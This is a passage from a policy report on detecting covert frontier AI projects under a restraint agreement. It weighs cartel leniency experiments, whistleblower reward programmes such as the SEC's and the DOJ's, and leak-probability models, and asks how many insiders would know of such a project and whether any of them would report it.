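When discussion carried no penalty, groups formed cartels 47 percent of the time. With a 15 percent chance of detection in each round and a fine of 10 percent of revenue, the figure fell to 27 percent. Adding leniency lowered it to 13 percent. None of the cartels that formed under leniency survived for more than one round. At least one member undercut the agreed price in 97 percent of them, and the authority caught the rest.

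Fewer cartels formed under leniency because groups more often fell one vote short, and about a tenth of the students refused every time. Individual students agreed to discuss prices about as often as they did under fines alone. This makes the result less reassuring for a verifier, because one refusal prevents a cartel of three, whereas the managers of a covert AI project can often replace an engineer who refuses to take part.

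Bigoni and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 390 students in Stockholm and Rome. The students played in pairs, and after each round a pair had an 85 percent chance of staying together. Each student chose a price from 0 to 12. If both competed normally, they would charge 3 and earn 100 points each, and if they colluded perfectly, they would charge 9 and earn 180 each. A student who undercut a partner charging 9 could earn 296 and leave the partner with 20.

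Cartels were legal under the first of the four main sets of rules. Under the other three, an existing cartel had a 10 percent chance of detection in each round, and each member faced a fine of 200. Members could report a cartel secretly when they set their prices, or openly after seeing what their partner had charged. Reporting brought no benefit under the fines-only rules. Under the leniency rules, a sole reporter escaped the fine, and under the reward rules, a sole reporter also received the partner's fine.

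| | Cartels legal | Fines only | Leniency | Leniency and reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the time that pairs were in a cartel | 96% | 58% | 26% | 23% |
| Chance per round that a member reported an existing cartel | – | 9% | 51% | 94% |
| Average price, all pairs | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Average price inside cartels | 5.0 | 6.1 | 7.0 | 5.3 |

Leniency more than halved the time that pairs spent in cartels, compared with fines alone. But average prices were almost the same as when cartels were legal, because the surviving cartels charged more. The average cartel price under leniency, 7.0, somewhat exaggerates this effect. A member who undercut the partner usually reported the cartel too, so the price war that followed took place outside the cartel and did not lower that average. In the first round in which a pair talked, cartel prices averaged 6.7 under leniency, 7.0 under fines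 alone and 5.9 when cartels were legal.

Bigoni and colleagues suspect that leniency made members more cautious about betrayal. Pairs seldom formed a new cartel after one member had secretly reported the other. Members who betrayed their first cartel after at least one round of cooperation later earned about 119 points a round under leniency, compared with 160 under fines alone. A member who expected lower earnings after a betrayal might stay loyal. Leniency could likewise deter many covert AI projects but leave a verifier with the few that are hardest to break up.

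Some students also reported out of anger. Under fines alone, students whose partner had undercut them reported the cartel 29 percent of the time, although they lost 200 points by doing so. To test whether these students wanted to discipline their partners for later rounds, the researchers ran a version with new partners each round. In the Rome sessions, where the researchers compared the two versions, reporting by cheated students didn't fall; it was 32 percent with new partners and 20 percent with continuing ones. A verifier might therefore hear from insiders who feel cheated, even if they gain nothing by talking.

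Rewards worked far better than in the earlier experiment. Students formed 120 cartels under the reward rules and reported 118 of them in the first round. Of the other two, one lasted a second round and one lasted until its members were separated. Average prices were closer to the competitive level of 3 than under any other rules.

However, students tried to start a cartel more often under the reward rules (48 percent of opportunities) than under leniency alone (38 percent). Many apparently wanted to trap their partner and collect the reward. No pair took turns reporting to share the rewards, the abuse that theorists had worried about. If people started covert AI projects for the same reason and reported them at once, they would waste investigators' time but might do little other harm.

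It is uncertain how much of this would carry over to real conspirators. The students in Stockholm and Rome earned about €25 on average, knew the exact chance of detection, and could communicate only by proposing prices. Real conspirators can reassure and threaten one another. Hinloopen and colleagues report that leniency works less well in experiments that allow free conversation, and Brisset and Peterlé (2025), in *Impact of Leniency Programs and Follow-on Damages on Cartel Deterrence*, call its effectiveness under those conditions "not clear-cut". The people in a covert AI project would talk every day, so the experiments that allow free conversation are probably the better guide.

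### Do cartel members race to confess?

Laboratory cartels often collapsed within a round or two, but members of real cartels confess much more slowly. Zhou studied 338 leniency applications in European cases decided between 1996 and 2014, and 54 percent came after an investigation had begun. Applications from the same cartel were about 32 weeks apart on average, with a median of 16 weeks.

Many applicants also had little left to lose. Stephan's *An Empirical Assessment of the European Leniency Notice* found that the 1996 scheme mainly rewarded members of cartels that were failing or had already failed. Most of the cases followed or coincided with American investigations of the same conduct. Zhou and Dennis Gärtner examined 16 years of Commission decisions and found that firms often applied long after their cartel had collapsed, according to the study's abstract, which Sokol posted in *Delays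 in Leniency Application*.

Europe's discounts for later applicants may explain some of the delay, a problem that Marvão and Spagnolo call "leniency inflation". But the American program grants leniency to only one firm per cartel, and Marshall and colleagues estimated that most applications there also come after an investigation has opened.

The Commission usually opens a case with simultaneous surprise inspections of several firms. Zhou's most useful finding for a verifier is that, after allowing for other influences, these raids made firms more likely to confess to separate cartels that shared a member with the one under investigation, but no more likely to confess to the investigated cartel itself. Among cartels with overlapping members, 44 percent of leniency applications came within six months of a raid on an overlapping cartel.

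This is hard to reconcile with the American lawyers' account of subpoenas setting off a rush to confess. The difference is possibly because Europe guaranteed full immunity only before an investigation, so a raid reduced what the firms could gain by confessing. The effect on other cartels makes sense under either system, because a firm under investigation in one market may expose its partners in another. If the same cloud provider served two covert AI projects, a raid on one could frighten the people behind the other into confessing.

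The European cartels in Zhou's earlier study lasted more than eight years on average, and the Commission then typically took nearly four years to investigate each one. A forbidden training run might take only months, so confessions at this pace would come too late to stop it.

### Why applications fell

Leniency applications in Europe had declined considerably by 2022, according to figures from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that Hinloopen and colleagues cite. There were signs of concern in the United States as well. Donald Klawiter argued that it was "time for a renaissance" in an essay for Competition Policy International's *25 Years of Leniency… Where Do Things Stand?* (2019), a collection marking the 25th anniversary of the American leniency policy.

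Fewer leniency applications could mean fewer cartels, but Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, rejected that explanation in 2021. She said only someone with "a very hopeful view of human nature" would think cartels were close to disappearing.

One suggested cause is private lawsuits. A 2014 European directive made it easier for cartel victims to claim compensation. Leniency cancels the fine but generally not the victims' claims, and a firm that confesses has to hand over evidence against itself. Bodnar, Fremerey and colleagues give the example of Lufthansa, which exposed an air cargo cartel and received full immunity from fines. The German railway company Deutsche Bahn then sued it for €1.76 billion.

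Bodnar and colleagues tested the effect of victims' claims for damages in the laboratory. The claims discouraged students from forming cartels, but made the cartels that did form more stable, because reporting became more expensive. The added stability disappeared when the reporting firm did not have to pay damages. This suggests that victims' claims and leniency can work together if the law protects the reporting firm from most of the damages.

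Paolo Buccirossi, Marvão and Spagnolo reach a similar conclusion using a model, which Hinloopen and colleagues describe. The three recommend minimising the confessor's liability while giving victims all the evidence against the cartel. In 2022 the Commission took the more limited step of issuing guidance reminding firms that national courts cannot order disclosure of their leniency statements in damages cases.

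The same problem could arise under a restraint agreement. A company that confessed to a covert project might escape its own government's sanction but still face lawsuits from competitors that had kept the agreement, or prosecution in another country. Its lawyers would advise it on all of these risks, so a pardon that covered only one penalty might persuade few companies to confess.

### When leniency has worked

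The 63-country study by Heim and colleagues gives the broadest evidence on when leniency programs succeed. Purchases of stakes in domestic rivals rose only where antitrust enforcement was effective, collusion was a crime and corruption was low. In other countries, firms apparently saw no need to replace their cartels. The evidence is indirect because the researchers measured share purchases, but it fits Hammond's three conditions: severe sanctions, a real fear of detection and predictable treatment.

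Other research supports the need for heavy sanctions. Juan Luis Jiménez, Manuel Ojeda-Cabral and José Manuel Ordóñez-de-Haro studied the 132 cartels that the Commission penalised between 1996 and 2020. According to Hinloopen and colleagues' summary of the study, cartels were more likely to confess when expected fines were higher and when their members were more varied. A project shared by an AI developer, a chip seller and a cloud provider would be varied in this sense.

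Higher fines, however, made the firms that led cartels less likely to confess. The leader of a covert AI project may therefore be the last to come forward, and heavy sanctions would mainly push its partners to confess.

A generous leniency policy can increase collusion when fines are low. Brisset, with François Cochard and Eve-Angeline Lambert, tested a rule like the American Amnesty Plus policy for firms that report a second cartel. The rule led to more reports when the fine was high, but the students in the experiment colluded more when it was low.

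The evidence on detection is more mixed than Hammond's account suggests. Hinloopen and colleagues cite an experiment in which leniency reduced cartels even though the authority had no chance of finding one on its own. In another, leniency worked better with a low chance of detection and a high fine than with a high chance and a low fine. If the fine is heavy, fear that a partner will confess can apparently replace some of the fear of investigators.

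Real firms seem to need more prompting to report a cartel than students in laboratory experiments do, judging by how many firms wait for an investigation. This may be because members of a real cartel have often worked together for years and know how far they can trust one another, while the students are anonymous strangers. A covert AI project inside an established company would resemble a real cartel more than a laboratory one. A verifier with harsh sanctions but no inspectors might therefore discourage new partnerships but do little to break up old ones.

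Trust in the promise of leniency has the most consistent support from practice. Confessions increased in both the United States and Europe after the authorities gave up their discretion over how to treat the first firm to report. Trust may also explain the link with low corruption, since confessing is dangerous if an official might sell the confession to the other cartel members or favour a better-connected firm. The Justice Department has had more than thirty years since 1993 to show that it keeps its promise. A new AI verifier would have no such record, so the first people to confess would have to rely on the wording of the law.

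## Do cash rewards bring insiders forward?

Rewards worked well in the Stockholm and Rome experiment, but real informants risk far more than the students did. Governments have paid informants for years, which provides some evidence on whether money makes a difference. Most of it comes from American financial fraud cases.

### How the SEC program works

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, to pay certain informants. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) sets out the conditions. The informant must come forward voluntarily, before the SEC or another listed authority has asked about the matter. The information must be original, meaning it comes from the informant's own knowledge or analysis. It must also lead to a successful enforcement action with sanctions above $1 million, so even an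 accurate tip earns nothing if investigators never use it.

If several informants contribute to one case, they share a single award of 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. When the SEC expects the maximum award to be $5 million or less, and nothing counts against the informant, it normally pays the full 30 percent. In other cases, it mainly considers how important the information was and how much the informant helped. The awards come from a fund of violators' penalties that held about $319 million at the end of September 2025.

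Informants can hide their names from the SEC by filing through a lawyer, but must identify themselves before they collect an award.

The awards vary widely from year to year. Smoak (2026) gives the newest figures in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, and Outten & Golden (2026), a law firm that represents whistleblowers, gives the total for 2024.

| Fiscal year (ending 30 September) | Awards to individuals | Total | Average |
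|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 47 | $255 million | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | 48 | $60 million | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | 65 | $158 million | $2.4 million |

A few huge cases account for much of the variation in yearly award totals. In fiscal year 2023 the SEC awarded almost $600 million, and nearly half of it went to one person. Awards also come years after the tips that earned them, so a low total in one year does not mean that fewer people came forward.

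Most people who send tips to the SEC never receive an award. It received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in fiscal year 2025, although two individuals sent roughly 12,000 of them. That year it granted awards to 48 people and denied them to 275, so about one in seven people whose claims it decided were successful. Many of the failed claims were probably weak, but an insider with good evidence can't be sure of doing much better.

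Even a successful claim may pay nothing. One informant in 2025 explained complicated transactions to investigators, pointed them to witnesses and documents, and won an award, but was not paid because the SEC had not yet collected anything from the offender. An insider who exposed a covert AI project could also go unpaid if the developer went bankrupt, or if the penalty was a prison term or the loss of its chips.

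A newer program is meant to pay sooner. In October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced what it called the first whistleblower program to pay an up-front award for tips that lead to criminal charges. *New $25 million whistleblower program promises big payouts sooner, DOJ says* (Viviani, 2026) reports that the program has $25 million and covers certain health-care offences and fraud against government programs. It is too new to have produced useful evidence.

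The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees derivatives, also pays whistleblowers. In September 2026, it granted 15 awards totaling over $158 million (Fuson, 2026, *CFTC Grants 15 Whistleblower Awards Totaling Over $158 Million*). The match with the SEC's annual total is a coincidence. In November, it awarded over $11 million more to 14 people (Claims Journal, 2026, *CFTC Awards Multiple Whistleblowers Over $11 Million for Tips*).

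### Suing on the government's behalf

An SEC informant hands over evidence and then depends on officials to act. The False Claims Act gives informants more control. If a company has cheated the federal government out of money, a private person can sue it in the government's name and keep part of what the court awards.

The informant files the lawsuit in secret, and the Justice Department has at least 60 days to investigate, a period courts often extend. If the Department takes over the case and wins, the informant generally receives 15 to 25 percent of the proceeds. If it declines, the informant can pursue the case alone and receive 25 to 30 percent of any proceeds. The company may have to pay three times what the government lost, so even a modest fraud can lead to a large reward.

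This arrangement offers some protection against a regulator that is too busy or too timid to act, although the Justice Department can still ask the court to dismiss a case. Its main limit is that the fraud must involve government money, but this can cover more than false invoices. *ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace to Pay Record $13M* (Smoak, 2026) describes a case, started by a whistleblower, in which two contractors paid $13 million to settle allegations that they had not met the cybersecurity requirements in their contracts with the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA. Such a breach is hard to see from outside but may be obvious to the company's own engineers.

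### Rewards for exposing cartels

Some competition authorities pay individual informants as well as pardoning companies. South Korea began paying them in the 2000s and from 2012 offered up to 3 billion won, about $2 million, for a cartel tip. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority raised its maximum from £100,000 to £250,000 in 2023. Rewards of this size might persuade an office manager, but the UK maximum is less than many senior AI researchers earn in a year.

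The American program has no fixed maximum. Since July 2025 the Justice Department's Antitrust Division has offered informants 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered when the recovery is at least $1 million. The Division relies on the Postal Service's legal power to pay rewards, so the offence must harm the Postal Service's property or revenue, as Whistleblower Network News' *Department of Justice Antitrust Division Announces Whistleblower Rewards Program* explains. Arnold & Porter's *Check Is in the Mail* (2026) predicts that officials will interpret this requirement loosely.

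The first award, in January 2026, fits that expectation. The Justice Department's *Antitrust Division and U.S. Postal Service Make First-Ever Whistleblower Payment* describes a conspiracy to rig online used-car auctions, which was linked to the Postal Service because the participants had mailed some documents. EBLOCK, which had bought one of the auction platforms and failed to stop the scheme promptly, agreed to pay a $3.28 million fine. The informant received $1 million, roughly the maximum share.

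The payment came six months after the program began, faster than most financial awards. But the bid-rigging described in the charges had ended in February 2022, more than three years before the program started. The case therefore shows that the Division will pay, but it doesn't show that a reward can interrupt an ongoing conspiracy.

Omeed Assefi, a senior official in the Division, made a much stronger claim that month. According to Jones Day's *Special Delivery* (2026), he described a "frenzy of people coming forward" and said criminal antitrust cases without a whistleblower were becoming rare. He gave no figures, and he had good reason to sound enthusiastic, since talk of informants frightens companies into confessing.

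### Do rewards expose and deter fraud?

The most cited evidence comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), in which Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. They found that employees had exposed about 17 percent of the frauds, more than auditors (10 percent) or the SEC (7 percent). The SEC's reward program did not yet exist, and most of the employees had no prospect of a reward.

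The government pays for much of health care, so employees who exposed fraud in that industry could often sue under the False Claims Act. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, compared with 14 percent in industries where such lawsuits were not available. We would expect a large difference like this if money matters. But health-care companies may also differ from others in ways that make fraud easier for employees to notice, and the study omits frauds that stayed secret.

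Deterrence is harder to measure, for the same reason as with cartels. In *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), Philip Berger and Heemin Lee compared companies before and after the Dodd-Frank Act. Some companies already faced a similar threat because state pension funds owned their shares and state laws let informants sue over frauds against the state. Berger and Lee used these companies as a comparison group because the Act changed less for them. They estimated that the likelihood of accounting fraud at the newly exposed companies fell by 12 to 22 percent relative to this group.

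The effect is useful but not overwhelming. It also reflects the whole package of rewards and protections against retaliation, so it does not isolate the effect of the money.

Jetson Leder-Luis found a larger effect in Medicare, the American health insurance program for older people. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (2023), he measured how Medicare spending on particular kinds of treatment changed after whistleblowers sued over them. He estimated what spending would have been without the lawsuits by combining data on similar treatments that no lawsuit had targeted. Settlements worth $1.9 billion led to savings of nearly $19 billion, because other providers also stopped making false claims.

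Medicare is a favourable setting for rewards. Thousands of hospitals and clinics can commit the same fraud, so one lawsuit warns all of them, and each false bill leaves a record that investigators can check. By contrast, only a few organisations could run a secret frontier AI project, and they might learn from a rival's exposure how to hide their work better.

Experiments remove some of the uncertainty about cause and effect. According to *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026), a review by Wallmeier (2023) concludes that financial rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing. This agrees with the cartel experiments, but researchers can't ask laboratory participants to risk their careers.

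### What thirty whistleblowers had in common

Ethan Beri and Mauricio Baker studied what moves people to report wrongdoing. They randomly chose 30 cases from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that supports whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. For each one, Beri spent about 90 to 180 minutes reading interviews, news reports and academic work, and filled in 58 fields about the person, the wrongdoing and what happened next. Beri and Baker also both worked on the analysis of detection methods by Baker, Kulp and colleagues.

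Many of the results are ranges because some facts were missing. For example, if 17 people definitely suffered retaliation and the record is unclear for three more, the share who suffered it is between 57 and 67 percent.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation responsible | at least 90% |
| Had taken some part in the wrongdoing | 20–33% |
| Had moral motives, at least in part | at least 87% |
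| Had a grudge | at least 33% |
| Had financial motives | 27% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Suffered damage to their career | 43–57% |

The typical whistleblower was well educated, about 45, and in a middle or senior position at a large organisation. Half reported the problem internally at first, but at least 83 percent eventually reported it outside the organisation. At least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing.

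Retaliation usually meant harassment or dismissal, but four people received death threats, three of them employees of private companies. Before reporting, at least 43 percent had worried about retaliation, at least 40 percent had worried that no one would act on the report, and at least 47 percent had felt social pressure.

These figures are weak evidence that morality matters and money doesn't, because only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them. The sample also leaves out the people a reward is meant to reach, those who knew about wrongdoing and kept quiet. Beri and Baker recorded what they could about colleagues who had stayed silent, but this information was too patchy to publish.

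A study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers by Kesselheim and colleagues (2010), cited by Beri and Baker, is more informative on this point. All its participants had sued under the False Claims Act and could expect a share of the proceeds, yet the top three motives they gave were integrity, justice and altruism. People have an obvious reason to describe themselves that way, so Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several accounts of each case and asking what each person stood to gain.

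The sample has other weaknesses, which Beri and Baker acknowledge. It contains only people who succeeded in exposing something, and mostly famous ones. Whistleblowers who stay anonymous are less likely to become famous, so the figure of 13 percent who sought anonymity is almost certainly too low. Retaliation may be overrepresented, since a fired engineer is more newsworthy than one who kept the job. Nearly three-quarters of the cases were American. And with only 30 cases, the 57 percent who suffered retaliation would be consistent with a true rate of about 40 to 75 percent, even if the sample were representative.

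The dataset is better evidence about the obstacles to reporting than about how often insiders report. Well-placed people with strong moral reasons to speak still hesitated because they feared for their jobs and doubted that anyone would listen. A reward can compensate for the risk to their jobs, but it is worth little to someone who expects the verifier to ignore the report.

### How large should the reward be?

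Suppose reporting would cost an insider K in lost earnings, legal trouble and damaged friendships. Let M be the value that the insider places on doing the right thing, R the reward, and q the chance of actually receiving it. Ignoring any aversion to risk, the insider gains by reporting when qR + M is greater than K, so the reward has to exceed

(K − M)/q.

Suppose an engineer would lose $6 million by coming forward, values a clear conscience at $1 million, and sees a one-in-four chance of payment. The engineer would need a reward of more than $20 million. If rewards are 30 percent of the money collected, the fine would have to be more than about $67 million, or more than $200 million if they are 10 percent.

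The formula also shows why protection and rewards work well together. If anonymity and job protection halved the engineer's expected loss to $3 million, the necessary reward would fall from $20 million to $8 million. Doubling the chance of payment would also halve the necessary reward. A verifier with little money might therefore do better by building a reputation for paying reliably than by advertising large rewards that few people expect to receive.

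The legal scholar Yehonatan Givati worked out the best reward for society in *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (2016). As Beri and Baker summarise his result, the reward rises with what the informant personally stands to lose and with what the wrongdoer expects to gain. If the reward does not make up for the informant's losses, nobody will come forward. It also has to be larger when the offence is more tempting, because deterrence then requires a higher chance of exposure, and the authorities have to pay more to raise that chance.

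Both considerations suggest that rewards should be large in AI, where the gains from cheating could be enormous and insiders who report it may give up very high salaries. Beri and Baker mention a claim by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

Beri and Baker recommend, however, that the reward always stay below the sanction. If it exceeds the sanction, a company and one of its employees can make money by staging a violation. With a fine of $20 million and a reward of $25 million, the company could break the law, have the employee report it, and split the extra $5 million with the employee.

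Keeping the reward below the sanction makes a staged violation unprofitable, but it may not deter a violation that is valuable in itself. If the company and the employee secretly share the reward, their combined penalty is only the sanction minus the reward. Suppose a violation is worth $15 million, the fine is $20 million and the reward is 30 percent of the fine, or $6 million. Without the reward, the company would lose $5 million by breaking the law and getting caught. With it, the company and the employee together gain $1 million. To prevent this, the sanction has to exceed the violation's value plus the reward.

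Such a plot would be risky, because the employee could keep the money or report the plot as well. But the possibility gives lawmakers a reason to raise sanctions along with rewards, as Beri and Baker advise.

### Objections to paying informants

Rewarding true reports also encourages people to make convincing false ones. Beri and Baker, following Givati, reply that the number of false tips matters less than how often they succeed. Suppose a guilty company has a 50 percent chance of a $100 million fine and an innocent one has a 2 percent chance. Breaking the law then adds $48 million to a company's expected fine. If the innocent company's chance rises to 30 percent, breaking the law adds only $20 million, so companies have less reason to obey it.

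Existing programs have some protection against false tips. A fabricated tip earns nothing unless it survives an investigation and leads to a sanction, and the SEC can permanently exclude anyone who submits three or more frivolous claims for awards. It excluded five people in fiscal year 2025. These measures do less to protect innocent companies from the burden of an investigation. In a race between AI developers, one company might benefit from a false tip that delayed a rival by two months, even if the tip never led to a fine.

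Payment could also crowd out moral motives. People who would have reported out of conscience may dislike looking as if they did it for money, or may start to treat the decision as a financial one. Beri and Baker note that the experiments Wallmeier reviewed conflict on this. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020), by Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo, is one of the more direct tests, and found that rewards substantially increased reporting with little crowding out.

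The field evidence also makes it unlikely that crowding out cancels the effect of rewards. Employees exposed a larger share of the frauds in health care, where they could be paid, than elsewhere. Small rewards may be the riskiest, since they could make a report look mercenary without making up for what the informant loses by reporting. A verifier could let informants refuse the money or give it to charity, which would help those who want their report to remain a moral gesture.

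Timing is a more serious problem for AI. When the award is a percentage of the sanction, an informant may gain by letting the offence grow. If the award is 20 percent of the fine, and an insider expects the fine to grow from $10 million today to $30 million in a year, waiting raises the expected award from $2 million to $6 million.

The SEC responds by cutting awards for unreasonable delay, which it did eight times in fiscal year 2025. If it halved the share in this example, waiting would still bring $3 million. The insider might still be persuaded to report now by the fear that a colleague will report first and take the award. The chance of that would have to exceed two in three without the cut, or one in three with it, for reporting now to be the better choice. Much of the incentive to report early therefore comes from competition between informants, which disappears if only one person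 knows the secret or the few who know trust each other.

Percentage awards are poorly suited to a danger that a verifier must stop before it fully develops. A restraint agreement could instead offer a large reward, set in advance, that shrinks as the covert project advances, so that an engineer who reports the chip purchase earns more than one who reports the finished model. The scheme would need funding from a source other than fines, because an early report may expose an offence too small to draw a large fine.

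Rewards can also attract more tips than an office can handle. Beri and Baker cite an estimate that the SEC had only 30 to 50 people to sift tens of thousands of tips a year. With 40 people, each would have had to review 675 of the 27,000 tips from fiscal year 2025, or about 375 without those from the two most prolific senders. The SEC received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals of all kinds that year, according to the law firm Orrick (2026), while its staff shrank by 17 percent, as Outten & Golden point out.

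Missing a good tip can do great harm. Harry Markopolos, an outside analyst and one of Beri and Baker's 30 cases, first warned the SEC about Bernard Madoff's investment fund in 2000. The SEC still had not stopped the fund, the largest Ponzi scheme in history, when it collapsed in 2008. Hiring more staff is the obvious remedy, and it would probably cost little compared with the awards. A verifier for AI might also receive fewer tips than the SEC, because far fewer people work on frontier models than trade shares. But it would need staff who could tell a forbidden training run from a lawful one within days.

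The last objection is that rewards could go to people who expose crimes they helped commit. Many find this unfair, and the prospect of payment could encourage people to join such crimes. But excluding every participant would rule out many informants, and those closest to a secret often have the best evidence. Between a fifth and a third of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample were complicit to some degree.

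American programs generally compromise by limiting rewards for informants who took part in the misconduct. The SEC reduces awards to those who participated or profited, as it did four times in fiscal year 2025, and pays nothing to anyone convicted of a related crime. Under the False Claims Act, a judge can cut the share of someone who planned the fraud. Junior participants can still hope for payment under these rules, but people are discouraged from starting an offence in order to report it.

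A reward does not protect a participant from prosecution, however. Bradley Birkenfeld, a banker at the Swiss bank UBS, told American authorities how the bank had helped wealthy clients evade tax. UBS paid $780 million in 2009 to settle the case. Birkenfeld pleaded guilty to his own part in the scheme and went to prison. In 2012, after his release, the US tax authority awarded him $104 million. Few engineers would agree in advance to go to prison, even for that much money, so the verifier would also need to be able to promise them a pardon.

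## How many people would know of a covert AI project, and would one of them talk?

Pardons and rewards work only if somebody knows the secret. How many people know depends on the size of the project and on what it has to hide.

### Who would know

A developer could break a restraint agreement in three main ways. It could lie about declared work, for example by giving a false account of how it trained a model. It could do undeclared work in a data center that the verifier knows about, or it could build a secret one. Baker and colleagues list the staff who would have information about each violation.

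| | Lies about declared work | Secret use of a known data center | Hidden data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers and engineers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Executives and officials who order or coordinate it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Specialists who defeat monitoring devices, if there are any | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data-center managers and operators | – | Yes | Yes |
| Designers and builders of the data center | – | – | Yes |
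| Suppliers of chips, power and other equipment | – | – | Yes |
| Finance, procurement and legal staff | – | – | Yes |

A hidden data center involves the most people, though an electrician who wires it may not know that it is illegal. Efforts to hide it better tend to involve still more people. For instance, a state could avoid detection by satellite by building underwater, but few companies have done this, and their employees could report the job. Tampering with chips is also hard to keep secret. A person with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that a change to an existing design normally needs several layers of approval, so many people at the manufacturer would know.

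Some violations need no unusual data center. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty from MIRI that also restricts research on better algorithms. Such research may need few chips, so perhaps only the researchers and their managers would know about it. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, which would make it easier for a verifier to interview them. A project that recruits from such a small group also risks approaching someone who refuses and reports the offer.

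The contributor lists that developers have published with some models are the best public guide to the size of a research team. Baker and colleagues counted 287 names for OpenAI's GPT-4 (including 85 that the developer called core contributors), 529 for Meta's Llama 3 (222 core) and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini (712 core).

These lists are dated, since they cover models from 2023 and 2024. They also define contributors differently and probably leave out most data-center and supplier staff. OpenAI's list excludes Microsoft, which provided the computing infrastructure for GPT-4. But a covert project would try to manage with fewer people than a lawful one, which has no reason to keep its team small.

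### A simple leak model

Suppose N insiders know about a project for T years, and each has a probability p of reporting it in any one year, whatever the others do. (Earlier, p was the chance that the verifier learns of the project at all. Here it applies to one person in one year.) The chance that everyone stays silent is (1 − p)^(NT), so the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − p)^(NT).

| Insiders | Duration | Yearly chance that each one reports | Chance of at least one report |
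|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 year | 1% | 95% |
| 300 | 3 months | 1% | 53% |
| 20 | 1 year | 1% | 18% |
| 20 | 1 year | 5% | 64% |
| 20 | 3 months | 5% | 23% |

The values of p are assumptions. Rewards and protection might raise p. That would make the most difference to small projects, because a 300-person project that lasts a year is already likely to leak if p is 1 percent.

The model also gives the size a project must reach before insiders alone can deter it. In the earlier example of a covert project worth $10 billion and a sanction of $20 billion, cheating stopped paying once the chance of exposure passed one in three. With p at 1 percent, that takes 41 insiders if the project lasts a year, or 162 if it lasts three months. If the project is worth $100 billion, the chance of exposure has to pass five in six, which takes 179 insiders over a year or 714 over three months. These figures are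 optimistic because they assume that the verifier believes the first report and acts on it before the project succeeds.

### Estimating p from exposed secrets

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated p from three secrets that came out: PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance program, which the contractor Edward Snowden exposed in 2013; the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from African-American men with syphilis; and the FBI laboratory's use of unsound forensic evidence. Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each secret came out, and calculated the lowest p that would fit.

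| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Yearly chance that each person leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 1 in 244,000 |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 1 in 238,000 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 1 in 4,100 |

All three rates are far below 1 percent. In the simple leak model, a 300-person AI project would have about a 0.1 percent chance of exposure in a year at the PRISM rate and a 7 percent chance at the FBI rate.

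Grimes deliberately used large headcounts. He wanted to show that certain popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the Moon landings, would need so many people that the secret would soon come out even if each person was extremely discreet. For PRISM he therefore counted the NSA's entire staff, though he thought far fewer people knew about the program.

The estimate depends heavily on who counts as knowing the secret. The FBI scandal centred on 28 specialists in hair analysis. If we count only them, and not all 500 laboratory staff, p rises to about 0.4 percent. A 300-person AI project would then have a 73 percent chance of exposure in a year, ten times the chance we get by counting all 500.

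In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), the philosopher Kurtis Hagen makes the headcount one of his main objections to the method. He also points out that all three secrets came out, and that nobody can count the secrets that were kept. Using only exposed cases probably makes p too high, while counting whole agencies makes it too low. Grimes acknowledges the first bias but thinks his cautious headcounts more than make up for it. He may be right, but three cases are too few to tell, especially when they differ so much. The Tuskegee researchers published their results in medical journals, whereas Snowden took great risks to reveal PRISM.

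Hagen also discusses an objection by another philosopher, M Dentith, that none of the people who exposed these secrets had been conspirators. Hagen replies that they at least worked within the institutions, so Grimes could fairly call them insiders. The distinction still matters to a verifier because leniency would have offered these people little, while a reward or better protection might have brought them forward sooner.

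The time until exposure can also overstate how long it takes for somebody to speak. Grimes starts the FBI count in 1992 because Frederic Whitehurst, who worked in the laboratory, was by then warning his superiors about its methods. Whitehurst sent them several hundred letters over the next five years, and they ignored him. The six years in the table therefore measure how long his reports took to have any effect. A verifier that took reports seriously could do much better than the FBI's management did, even if insiders were no more willing to talk.

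Grimes's formula is also slightly different from the simple leak model. He puts the chance of exposure at

1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N)),

where t is the number of years. The term in the inner brackets can't exceed 1, so the chance of exposure within a year can't exceed 63 percent, however many people know. This explains why the largest hoaxes he considered, with more than 400,000 participants each, all take between three and four years to reach a 95 percent chance of exposure. For 300 people with p at 1 percent, his formula gives 61 percent after a year instead of 95.

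Grimes's original paper also implied that the overall chance of exposure could fall as conspirators died or left. Grimes (2016) fixed this error in *Correction*, and in the revised version the chance never falls. For an AI project, staff turnover would probably make exposure more likely, because engineers who leave still know the secret and their replacements have to learn it.

### Why insiders don't act independently

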